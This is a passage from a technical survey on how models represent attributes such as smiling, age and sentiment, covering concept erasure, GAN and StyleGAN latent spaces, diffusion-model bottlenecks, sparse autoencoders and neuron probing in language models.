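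| Training | Pose, from the identity units | Same person, from the identity units |
|---|---|---|
| likelihood only | 95.8% | 0.640 |
| pose labels connected to the pose units | 86.6% | 0.656 |
| identical identity units for two photographs of one person | 57.4% | 0.922 |
| both of these | 49.1% | 0.934 |
| matching pairs pulled together and others pushed apart, in both groups | 8.7% | 0.975 |

When the model was trained on the likelihood alone, the identity units predicted the pose almost as well as the pose units did, at 96.6%. An architecture that could separate the two therefore doesn't do so unless labels or matched pairs indicate which information belongs in which units. The pose accuracy in the last row is near the 7% expected from guessing among 15 equally common poses. But these tests are linear, and the constrained RBMs show that units may still hold information that a linear probe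 can't detect.

For the digits with black and white swapped, one unit represented the swap and 1,000 others represented the shape. The shape units predicted the swap with 50.8% accuracy, which is chance level. A linear classifier using the shape units misclassified 1.84% of the digits, compared with 5.18% for an ordinary RBM with 1,000 units and 2.22% for one with 4,000. The multiplication helps here because an ordinary RBM needs separate strokes for black digits and white ones.

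### Adversaries, masked gradients and erasure

The more common way to remove a label from hidden units is adversarial training. It trains a classifier to predict the label from those units while training the model to make it fail, by maximising

log-likelihood − α · (log-likelihood of the best classifier)

where α sets how much weight to give the second goal. Lample and colleagues used adversarial training in 2017 for Fader Networks, an encoder and decoder that edit attributes in pictures. An adversary can be a deep network, so it can attack nonlinear traces that the first-order constraint leaves behind. The drawback is that the two networks chase each other, and training can become unstable. If the classifier is linear, the best outcome for the model is known in advance, namely zero correlation for every unit. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues could therefore replace the contest with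 a projection.

Gradient routing instead masks the gradient according to an example's label, so that only chosen units learn from that example. It does not constrain the weights, and the other units may still learn the label from unlabelled examples.

All these methods change how a model trains. *LEACE* edits the hidden values of a finished model. For a yes-or-no label its formula reduces to

x → x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

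where x lists the hidden values for one example, μ is their average, Σ their covariance table and c their covariances with the label. Like the projection of the weights, this removes something along the line between the class averages. The amount differs, because the formula takes it from the best linear estimate of the label given all the units. The paper proves that no other edit of the form Px + b makes the label invisible to linear probes with a smaller average squared change. The projection used for the RBM lacks this property, but that probably matters little there, since the weights keep adjusting after each projection.

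The more recent paper *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant of this method that also preserves the covariance between the representation and a second label that should be kept, such as age when removing smiles. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares both methods with RLACE, a linear version of the adversarial contest in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the concept and a limited linear edit is chosen to prevent it.

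Erasing a label leaves it ambiguous, as in the fully constrained RBMs. Reversing the label's covariance with the representation is the counterpart of flipping a released unit, and *MidSteer* (2026) calls it concept switching. Subtracting the LEACE term once brings the covariance to zero, and subtracting it again restores the covariance's original size with the opposite sign. *MidSteer* also shows that steering a generative model to delete a concept, by removing one direction from its hidden values, is a special case of LEACE when those values have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation with each other.

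## Image generators: GANs and diffusion models

GANs overtook RBMs as image generators in the 2010s, and diffusion models have since overtaken GANs. Both GANs and diffusion models produce far more realistic faces than RBMs do. Researchers have searched the hidden layers of both for attributes such as smiling, glasses and age, and have found them in single units, in groups of units, or in directions that run across a whole layer, depending on the model and the layer.

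### Models that receive the label

A generator that receives the label as an input doesn't have to learn it on its own. A class-conditional GAN gets the class along with its random vector. Stable Diffusion and similar models get a text prompt, which reaches the denoising network through cross-attention layers, where each part of the image draws on the words of the prompt. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that classifier-free guidance runs the network once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then amplifies the difference between the two outputs.

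If a text-to-image model has a smile direction in its hidden layers, that direction may come from the word "smiling" in its training captions. The fair comparison with an ordinary RBM is therefore a model trained on images alone. The GANs and face diffusion models below were trained this way, and researchers use labels only afterwards, to search the trained model for such directions. Most work with sparse autoencoders uses text-to-image models instead.

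### Matching GAN units to objects

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) searched Progressive GANs for single units that represent objects. These networks turn a random vector into an image through a series of convolutional layers. Each layer holds a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel covers the whole image at low resolution. The paper counted each channel as one unit.

A separate segmentation network marked which pixels of each generated image belonged to a table, a sofa or one of several hundred other classes. To compare a unit with a class, the researchers enlarged the unit's activation grid to the size of the image, kept the area above a threshold, and divided the overlap between this area and the pixels of that class by their union. The result is 1 for an exact match and 0 for no overlap.

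In a GAN trained on dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room GAN, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. Any score above 0.05 counted as a match, which is a lenient standard, but people who looked at the living-room units also gave 201 of the 512 a consistent name.

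The result depended strongly on the layer. In the first convolutional layer, one step from the random vector, almost no unit matched an object. Units that matched objects appeared in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. One model can therefore be much more entangled in one layer than in another, whereas an RBM has only one hidden layer.

### Switching groups of units off

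A unit that matches an object doesn't necessarily cause it to appear, so Bau and colleagues set units to zero and counted how many of the object's pixels disappeared. They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. They couldn't test every group, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead, they gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly to force it, and adjusted all the weights together to maximise the difference between the image with the units forced on and the image with them off. They added a penalty to keep the group small.

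In a GAN trained on conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that objects are harder to remove when nearly all the training images include them, since nearly every bedroom has a window.

The reverse experiment forced on 20 "door" units at one place in a church scene. On a building, this produced a door that fitted the size and style of the wall, but in the sky or on a tree it produced no door, so later layers can override what an earlier layer encodes.

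In another test, they hand-picked 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws. Switching these off improved the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The improvement therefore depended on which units were switched off, and the RBM flips lacked this kind of control.

An object occupies an area of the image, so a channel can match it by being active there. This could work for a smile, but age shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face.

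### One direction for each attribute

The input to a GAN is a list z of random numbers, usually 512, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Rotating z doesn't change this distribution, and the first layer of a Progressive GAN can undo the rotation. So, as with the Gaussian RBM, training doesn't favour putting an attribute in a single entry of z.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for directions instead. They generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN and scored each with a classifier trained on CelebA. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them to predict the attribute from z. The attribute's direction, n, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's flat boundary. The table shows the linear classifiers' accuracy on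 the 6,000 high- and low-scoring faces held out from training, and on the other 480,000 faces.

| | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The top row is higher because it leaves out ambiguous faces, so it overstates how well a single direction captures smiling. If the smile scores follow a bell curve and half the faces count as smiling, an accuracy of 78.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 between the scores and the position along n. Position along n would then leave about 39% of the variance in smiling unexplained.

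To edit a face, one adds a multiple of the direction n to z and runs the generator again. This changed each of the five attributes, but too large a step made the face look like a different person. The edit changes all 512 entries of z slightly. If n favours no entry in particular, a typical entry has a correlation of about 0.04 with the position along n, and the largest correlation is about 0.14. A histogram of these correlations would make the smile look too spread out to locate, even though moving z along one straight line controls it.

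### Directions that drag other attributes along

When z is normally distributed, the correlation between its positions along two directions equals the cosine of the angle between them. Shen and colleagues compared these cosines with the correlations between the attribute scores of the generated faces.

| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation in the faces |
|---|---|---|
| age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
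| gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Moving a face one unit towards glasses therefore also moves it 0.52 towards male and 0.38 towards old. Shen and colleagues trace this partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. The fifth section described the same cause. Smiling barely overlaps with the other four attributes, although the small negative value means that smiling faces lean slightly towards female.

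They removed the overlap by subtracting the unwanted part of the direction,

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Subtracting 0.52 times the gender direction from the glasses direction gives a new direction. A step along it moves the face 0.73 units towards glasses without changing its position along the gender direction. In the paper's example images, faces edited this way gained glasses or aged without changing gender.

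The subtraction works only if the linear classifier finds the overlap. In StyleGAN, a later design, moving along the age direction in one latent space also added glasses. The age and glasses directions were nearly perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract. A small cosine between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that editing one attribute leaves the other unchanged.

### StyleGAN's second latent space

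Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that z has to be entangled to some degree. If the training faces include no long-haired men, the generator must still map the whole bell curve of z to faces that do occur, so it has to bend the mapping until the missing combination disappears. Hair length and gender then can't vary along straight, independent directions in z.

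StyleGAN avoids this by passing z through a mapping network of eight layers, which turns it into a second list of 512 numbers, w. Nothing fixes the distribution of w, so the mapping can leave gaps where combinations are missing. A separate linear formula for each layer of the generator then converts w into "styles", a scale yₛ and a shift y_b for every channel, which act on the channel's grid x as follows:

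x → yₛ · (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + y_b

The formula first removes the channel's previous average and spread, so each style affects only one convolution before the next style replaces it. Random noise added at every layer determines details such as the placement of individual hairs. The discriminator and the training objective stayed the same.

To compare the spaces, Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with 40 classifiers for the CelebA attributes, and dropped the half with the least certain labels. For each attribute they fitted a linear boundary in z or w and measured the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the side of the boundary is known. Their score is the exponential of the sum of the 40 entropies, so lower is better. The last column converts the score to an average per attribute.

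| Generator | Space | Score | Uncertainty left per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| traditional | z | 10.78 | 0.086 bits |
| traditional, with a mapping network | z | 170.29 | 0.185 bits |
| traditional, with a mapping network | w | 6.52 | 0.068 bits |
| style-based, with a mapping network | w | 3.79 | 0.048 bits |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator made z much more entangled, while w was less entangled than the original z. Image quality also improved, so a generator can produce better images even when its input is more entangled. Karras and colleagues noticed that, late in training, image quality kept improving while w slowly became more curved, meaning that small steps in w changed the image more. They left open whether this trade-off can be avoided.

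### One channel for a smile

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, examined the styles themselves. StyleGAN2, a revised version of StyleGAN, has one style value per channel. Its generator for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 of these values, of which 6,048 act on image features and 3,040 on colour output. Wu and colleagues calculated DCI, the three-part score described in the second section, using 31 CelebA attributes and only the clearest 2% of examples at each end of each attribute.

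| Space | Numbers per image | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| styles | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Linear formulas compute the styles from w, so the styles contain no information that w lacks. They do provide more axes, some of which line up with attributes. This alignment is unlikely to be chance, since the closest of 9,088 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.18 with any given direction. One likely reason is that the style formula treats each channel separately. Rotating a layer's channels into one another would change the image, so rotations are not all equivalent, as they are in a Gaussian hidden layer.

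Wu and colleagues then looked for single channels that control an attribute. They took 1,000 clear examples of each attribute, such as smiling, and ranked the channels by how far and how consistently their values differed from the average over all faces. They checked the top 30 by hand. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that changed the attribute without visibly changing others. Smiling had exactly one, which ranked first, and glasses had four. For smiles, grey hair and sideburns, 20 examples were enough to put a working channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, if the search covered only channels active in the relevant part of the face.

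The other ten attributes had no such channel. "Young" resembles the labels built from many features, because wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had a channel, so changing someone's age takes several channels. "High cheekbones" resembles the attributes that occur together, and Wu and colleagues note that it goes along with smiling in the training photographs.

To measure side effects, the researchers changed one attribute by a fixed amount and recorded how much the classifier scores for all the others moved. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing single channels disturbed the other attributes less than using the directions of Shen and colleagues or those from principal component analysis. Because a classifier could fail to detect lipstick on a man, presumably because its training images showed lipstick mostly on women, the researchers relied on changes in the score rather than its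 sign.

A channel that controls the smile may not be the only one that contains information about it. All 9,088 values come from the same 512 numbers, so many of them may differ between smiling and unsmiling faces. Changing one channel alone also produces a combination of values that the mapping network would normally never produce, yet the published faces still look natural.

### What counts as a hidden unit in a diffusion model

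A GAN computes its image in one pass from one short list of numbers. A diffusion model runs its network many times, and *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out that it therefore has a latent space for every step. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists other candidates for the latent space, such as the encoded prompt and, in models like Stable Diffusion, the compressed image that the model denoises.

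Most work on faces uses the bottleneck of the denoising network, which is usually a U-Net. A U-Net shrinks the image to a coarse grid with many channels and then enlarges it. The bottleneck is the coarsest layer, and researchers call its activity over all denoising steps the h-space. Skip connections carry finer detail around the bottleneck. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the bottleneck activity of two generated faces while keeping the random noise of each. This exchanged high-level features such as gender but not the backgrounds. The bottleneck therefore determines most of the attributes people care about, but not the whole image.

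### Editing the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, showed how to edit a finished model through its bottleneck. At step t, the noisy image xₜ contains a share αₜ of the original image's variance, and the network predicts the noise ε in it. This gives an estimate of the clean image,

P = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ

and the sampler, in the version without fresh noise, moves to the next image by

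xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · P + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε

Adding an offset to the bottleneck changes ε by Δ. If αₜ is 0.50 and αₜ₋₁ is 0.51, the change in P moves the next image by −0.714Δ and the change in the second term moves it by +0.700Δ, so the two nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply the offset only when computing P, which leaves the full −0.714Δ. They do this in the early steps, when the image's overall content takes shape. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which builds on the method, ordinary steps follow, and the last steps add fresh noise.

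Haas and colleagues applied the offset to both terms, which requires only one run of the network per step instead of two. They found that edits were weaker but still worked; small changes can add up over many steps.

Kwon and colleagues optimised their offsets until the resulting image matched a text description according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. The label therefore comes from CLIP, and the diffusion model was never given it. They report that the same offset has the same effect on different images, that its size controls the strength of the edit, and that offsets for different attributes add up. One would expect these properties if each attribute had its own direction.

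### Finding directions without labels

Haas and colleagues found such directions without any text or labels. They generated random faces with a diffusion model trained only on CelebA images, recorded the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the principal components separately for each step. For each rank, they joined the components from all steps into one candidate direction. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the face, and longer random directions degraded it.

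A smile in a photograph probably overlaps with many principal components of the pixels, as the fourth section explained, but one principal component of the bottleneck was enough to change it. The evidence for this consists of example faces and doesn't include how often an edit succeeded or what else it changed. Most of the bottleneck components altered the whole face, and smiling was the only local change among them.

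For local changes, Haas and colleagues found the small changes to one image's bottleneck that most alter the predicted clean image. This produced directions that opened the eyes or raised the eyebrows, with similar effects on other faces. The team also used labels to find directions for smiles, glasses, age and gender, and removed overlaps between them by linear projection, much as Shen and colleagues had done in a GAN.

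Other methods take their directions from elsewhere in the model. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found editing directions in the noisy image itself, using the geometry of the map from the image to the network's features. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) adapts an older GAN method to calculate directions from the weights of the self-attention layers, without generating any images. In a face model, it finds directions that align with age, gender and smiling. All these methods look for directions rather than single units.

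### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

Since 2024, researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders, which the fifth section introduced, on the activity of diffusion models. The autoencoder computes its features f from a vector x of activations and then reconstructs x:

f = S(Wx + b) and x′ = Vf + c

W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of biases. S keeps only some of the values, such as the largest. Each column of V is the direction that one feature adds to the original units. *TIDE* (2025) applies the method to diffusion models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. It starts from the premise that single neurons respond to several features because of superposition.

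These features are easier to interpret than one might expect of a layer with mixed units. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found highly interpretable features in SDXL Turbo, which generates an image in a single step, then follows how concepts develop over the many steps of an ordinary model. *SAeUron* (2025) trains one autoencoder on several steps of Stable Diffusion and uses its features to remove unwanted concepts. Because concepts are represented differently across a U-Net's attention blocks and across steps, *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary to cover them all. When its features were used to suppress nudity, only one image from a test set of prompts still triggered a nudity detector.

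This supports directions over single units, but it isn't a direct comparison on a face attribute, and it mostly concerns models that received text in training. *SAeUron* mentions a possible exception, a study that sampled a diffusion model without a condition and linked its features to particular classes, using a separate autoencoder for each step. The model may still have been trained with a condition. *CASL* (2026) comes closer to the face experiments by training an autoencoder on bottleneck activity and also testing on FFHQ, the face photographs used for StyleGAN.

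Sparse features need not match labels either. The four faces in the first section combine smiling or not smiling with light from the left or right. A sparse autoencoder with four features could use one each for smiling, not smiling, left and right, with two active for every face. It could also use one feature per face, with only one active at a time. The second option reconstructs the faces equally well and is sparser, so training favours it, even though none of its features represents smiling. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have about a million combinations, too many for most autoencoders to give each its own feature, so the problem is most likely with a few attributes that matter a great deal.

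### The same attributes in an RBM

| Model and layer | Smiling | Glasses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBM, hidden units | spread over many units | set by one unit after constrained training | not tested |
| Progressive GAN, z | one direction, almost separate from the others | one direction, overlapping with gender and age | one direction, overlapping with gender and glasses |
| StyleGAN2, styles | one channel | any of four channels | several channels together |
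| diffusion model, bottleneck | one principal component | one direction, found with labels | one principal component |

The RBM seems to be the exception, but partly because researchers measured different things. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues measured how strongly each unit correlates with smiling, whereas the researchers who studied z and the bottleneck started by looking for directions. Measured one unit at a time, z would look as spread out as the RBM's hidden layer. A linear probe could also predict smiling from the RBM's hidden layer, with an AUC above 0.9. If the probe's output follows bell curves of equal width in two classes of equal size, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%, not far from the 78.5% that Shen and colleagues got for z on all faces.

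Even these two numbers aren't properly comparable. The RBM probe classifies real black-and-white photographs, 64 by 64 pixels and labelled by people, while the GAN's classifier uses the random codes behind generated colour images labelled by another network. StyleGAN2's DCI scores also use only the clearest examples, and in z the same kind of selection raised the accuracy for smiles from 78.5% to 96.9%.

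Editing these models also differs from editing an RBM, whose unchanged units can restore the old label during sampling. A GAN computes each layer once, so only later layers can counteract a changed channel. A diffusion model, like an RBM, feeds its output back into the network, but the editor adds the offset again at every step. The values in z, the styles and the bottleneck can also change by small amounts, unlike the RBM's binary units.

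StyleGAN2 still differs from the ordinary RBM, because changing the value of one continuous channel changed the smile, even though training included no constraint. This shows that unlabelled training can produce a unit for a smile if the architecture gives single channels a special role. Comparing the two models by the same standard would require training both on the same images, changing the best 1, 10 and 100 units in each, and using the same classifier to count how many faces start to smile and measure how far the other attributes move.

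## Language models: single neurons, groups of neurons and directions

StyleGAN2's smile channel has an earlier counterpart in a language model. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly one character. They gave it no sentiment labels, yet one of its 4,096 hidden units tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

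### The sentiment neuron

The network was a type of LSTM, which reads text one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Radford and colleagues ran the network over each text and trained a linear probe to classify texts from the final state. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the probe was 91.8% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, which combined 30 models.

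Radford and colleagues fitted the probe with a penalty on the absolute weights, which helped most when they had few labels. That happens when most of the inputs are irrelevant, so they inspected the weights and found one unit that corresponded to sentiment. On full-length film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of its final values had two separate humps, one for each class. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They concluded that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

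The unit also controlled the sentiment of generated text. Holding it at +1 at every step made the network write praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and holding it at −1 made it write complaints. The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The paper gives samples but not how often the method worked.

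Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the unit formed, and offer two guesses. One is that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. The other is that the LSTM updates each unit separately:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here cₜ is the unit's value at step t, fₜ is the share of the old value that it keeps, and iₜ is the share of a new value gₜ that it adds. With f at 0.99, a unit keeps 37% of its value after 100 steps, and with f at 0.5 it keeps almost none. Rotating the state would mix units that keep their values with units that lose them, so rotated states are not equivalent to the original, unlike in a Gaussian RBM. A unit that keeps its value is a good candidate for storing a label that stays the same throughout a review.

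### What the other 4,095 units contain

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much information about sentiment remains in the network without that unit. They used the original weights and trained new probes on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the treebank, on two other sets of short reviews and on IMDB.

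| Units given to the probe | Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| all except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit never reduced performance by as much as one percentage point, and slightly improved it on the treebank. The unit alone was about three points worse than the whole layer on the short texts, and less than one point worse on IMDB, the dataset on which the original conclusion was based.

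Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, trained a probe on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these probes beat the sentiment unit on the treebank, and a few other single units came close to it. By the two tests in the second section, sentiment is both concentrated and redundant. The best unit is nearly enough to read sentiment when it is the only one kept, and sentiment can still be read from the rest of the layer when that unit is removed.

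This is consistent with the experiment in which the unit controlled the text, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the probe's inputs and left it in the running network. Other units may contain sentiment information partly because they receive it from the sentiment unit at each step, which would also explain why fixing that one unit was enough to change the output.

The neuron appeared again when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and when Nvidia reproduced it, both times with the opposite sign. If training did not favour any arrangement, the label should have been spread differently in each run, so something in the design or the data must favour a single unit.

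Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the treebank reduced the accuracy of the probe on the whole final state from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. A probe on the state averaged over the text still reached 89.13%. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30%. The final state therefore represents the sentiment of the most recent words more than that of the whole text.

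### Probes limited to k neurons

Most language models are now transformers. In the notation of this section, h is the residual stream, the running vector from the first section, at one token. Each feed-forward layer adds

Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, with aⱼ = GELU(rⱼ · h + bⱼ)

to h. Neuron j reads the stream along the direction rⱼ, and GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, mostly suppresses negative values. The result aⱼ sets how much of the vector wⱼ the neuron writes back.

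In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing on seven transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, testing over 100 labels, including the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupation of a person mentioned. The table shows the average F1 score in the best layer. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1.

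| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| largest difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

The search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences and stopped after a minute. It was hardly better than simple ranking. The random neurons also did fairly well, which means many neurons contain some information about a typical label.

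The average conceals large differences between labels:

| Label | Neurons needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| the text is in French | one | in the smallest model, setting it to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% |
| the code is in the language Go | one | on the word "return", it is active only in Go code |
| the phrase "social security" | a few, all mixed | the sum of three neurons separates it almost perfectly from other phrases |
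| a factual statement is false | about 1,000 | accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons |

Gurnee and colleagues explain why mixed neurons can represent phrases well. Only one phrase can end at a given word, so two phrases never activate the same neurons at once. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for some other phrases, and every other phrase activates at most one of the three. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase, so the sum identifies "social security" even though no single neuron does.

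Falsehood is the clearest case of a label spread across many neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe detected a pattern that accompanies any unexpected ending, rather than falsehood itself. A label can also need several neurons because it combines simpler labels. A model might represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, so predicting the label well would take all three. The majority label in the fifth section is a larger example of the same kind.

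Accuracy can also rise quickly with the number of neurons in a generative model of molecules written as text. For one label from ClinTox, a dataset on drug toxicity, *BARTSmiles* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.77 with one neuron and 0.987 with seven. The paper describes this label as one of its easiest.

### When one neuron only seems to be enough

A sparse probe's result depends heavily on the negative examples, which are the ones that lack the label. Gurnee and colleagues compared "social security" with phrases that contain only one of the two words, and many single neurons separated them almost perfectly. In a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare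 among the random negative examples to affect the score much.

Model size can also affect how widely a label is spread. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with 12,000 in the smallest, removing one French neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. Larger models may have more than one neuron for the same function. They may also split a label into narrower categories. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and online shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron has a clearer meaning.

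Gurnee and colleagues found that labels needed fewer neurons on average as models grew, but the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Their largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones, so the trend may not continue.

### A direction built from many neurons

Let d be a direction of length 1 in the residual stream. The position of h along it is d · h, and a feed-forward layer changes that position by

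Σⱼ aⱼ(d · wⱼ)

Any neuron whose output vector wⱼ isn't perpendicular to d contributes to the label. Hundreds of neurons that fire for different reasons can therefore each add a little to it, and a single weighted sum of the stream's entries still gives the total.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a direction for sentiment in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early transformer from OpenAI. Some neurons write along this direction far more strongly than most. One is active on "however" and similar words when they follow something negative. Another responds to negative words after a contraction with "not", and a third to the phrase "not hesitate". Together these neurons help to update a running estimate of sentiment, though none of them is a sentiment neuron.

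Like the hidden layer of a Gaussian RBM, the stream has no preferred axes apart from effects of the optimiser, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, so it makes little sense to look for that estimate in a single entry. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the stream has 4,096 entries, so a unit vector that favours none of them has entries with a typical size of 1/64. The feed-forward layer does have preferred axes, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that single neurons in the early layers predicted compound words better than random combinations of neurons did.

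Whether a label looks like a direction can depend on how people define the label. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, and only nonlinear probes could read whether a square held a black or a white piece. Researchers later found that linear probes succeeded if the label was whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Working out a piece's colour from this label also requires knowing whose turn it is, so colour depends on a combination of two facts, like the label in the second section that depends on whether two units agree.

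### Steering with class averages

The simplest way to find a label's direction is to subtract one class average from the other:

w = (average of h over texts with the label) − (average of h over texts without it)

This is q(1), the label direction of the RBM study, calculated from hidden values instead of pixels. To read the label, one computes w · h. To steer the model towards it, one adds a multiple of w at every token while the model writes:

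h → h + αw

Near the output the effect is easy to calculate. The model gives each possible next token t a score uₜ · h and converts the scores to probabilities, so adding αw multiplies the odds of token t against token s by

e^(α(uₜ − uₛ) · w)

if one ignores the normalisation before the output. With α = 4 and a difference of 0.5 between the two tokens along w, the odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. Earlier in the network, later layers also react to the change, and a large enough α pushes h to values that they rarely met in training.

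As with the GAN directions in the previous section, the edit changes every entry, yet only one number controls its strength.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

Class averages require choosing a label and collecting examples. A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels, and people name them afterwards. Its formulas, from the previous section, are f = S(Wx + b) and x′ = Vf + c, where x is the activity of one layer at one token and f is a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero.

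Training takes x from a large body of text and minimises

|x − x′|² + λ · (number of active features)

The first part of the training loss measures reconstruction error, and the second adds λ for each active feature. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each feature has a threshold. Inputs below the threshold are set to zero, and the rest pass through unchanged.

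For example, suppose a layer with two units represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. When only the second feature is on, at strength 2, the layer's activity is (−1, 1.73). Both units are active, and both also help represent the third feature. Suppose the autoencoder uses the same three directions for W and V, with biases of zero and thresholds of 0.4. The encoder's inputs are −1, 2 and −1, so only the second feature exceeds its threshold, and the decoder restores (−1, 1.73) exactly. The autoencoder has turned a label spread over two mixed units into a single active feature.

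The method relies on few features being on at once. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the inputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder picks out the right two features but at half their true strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest thinking of an autoencoder as a large set of linear probes without known labels. They take a feature's direction from the decoder V, not the encoder W, because, as Haufe and colleagues showed, weights that detect a signal may also correct for noise.

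### Feature splitting and absorption

An autoencoder's penalty on active features can itself spread a label across several features. Suppose that texts about dogs have the activation vector g + s and texts about other animals have g, where g and s are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for "animal" and one for "dog" needs two active features for every dog. If the direction of the "dog" feature changes to (g + s)/√2, that feature alone can reconstruct g + s. Both solutions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. In the second, the "animal" feature is off whenever the animal is a dog.

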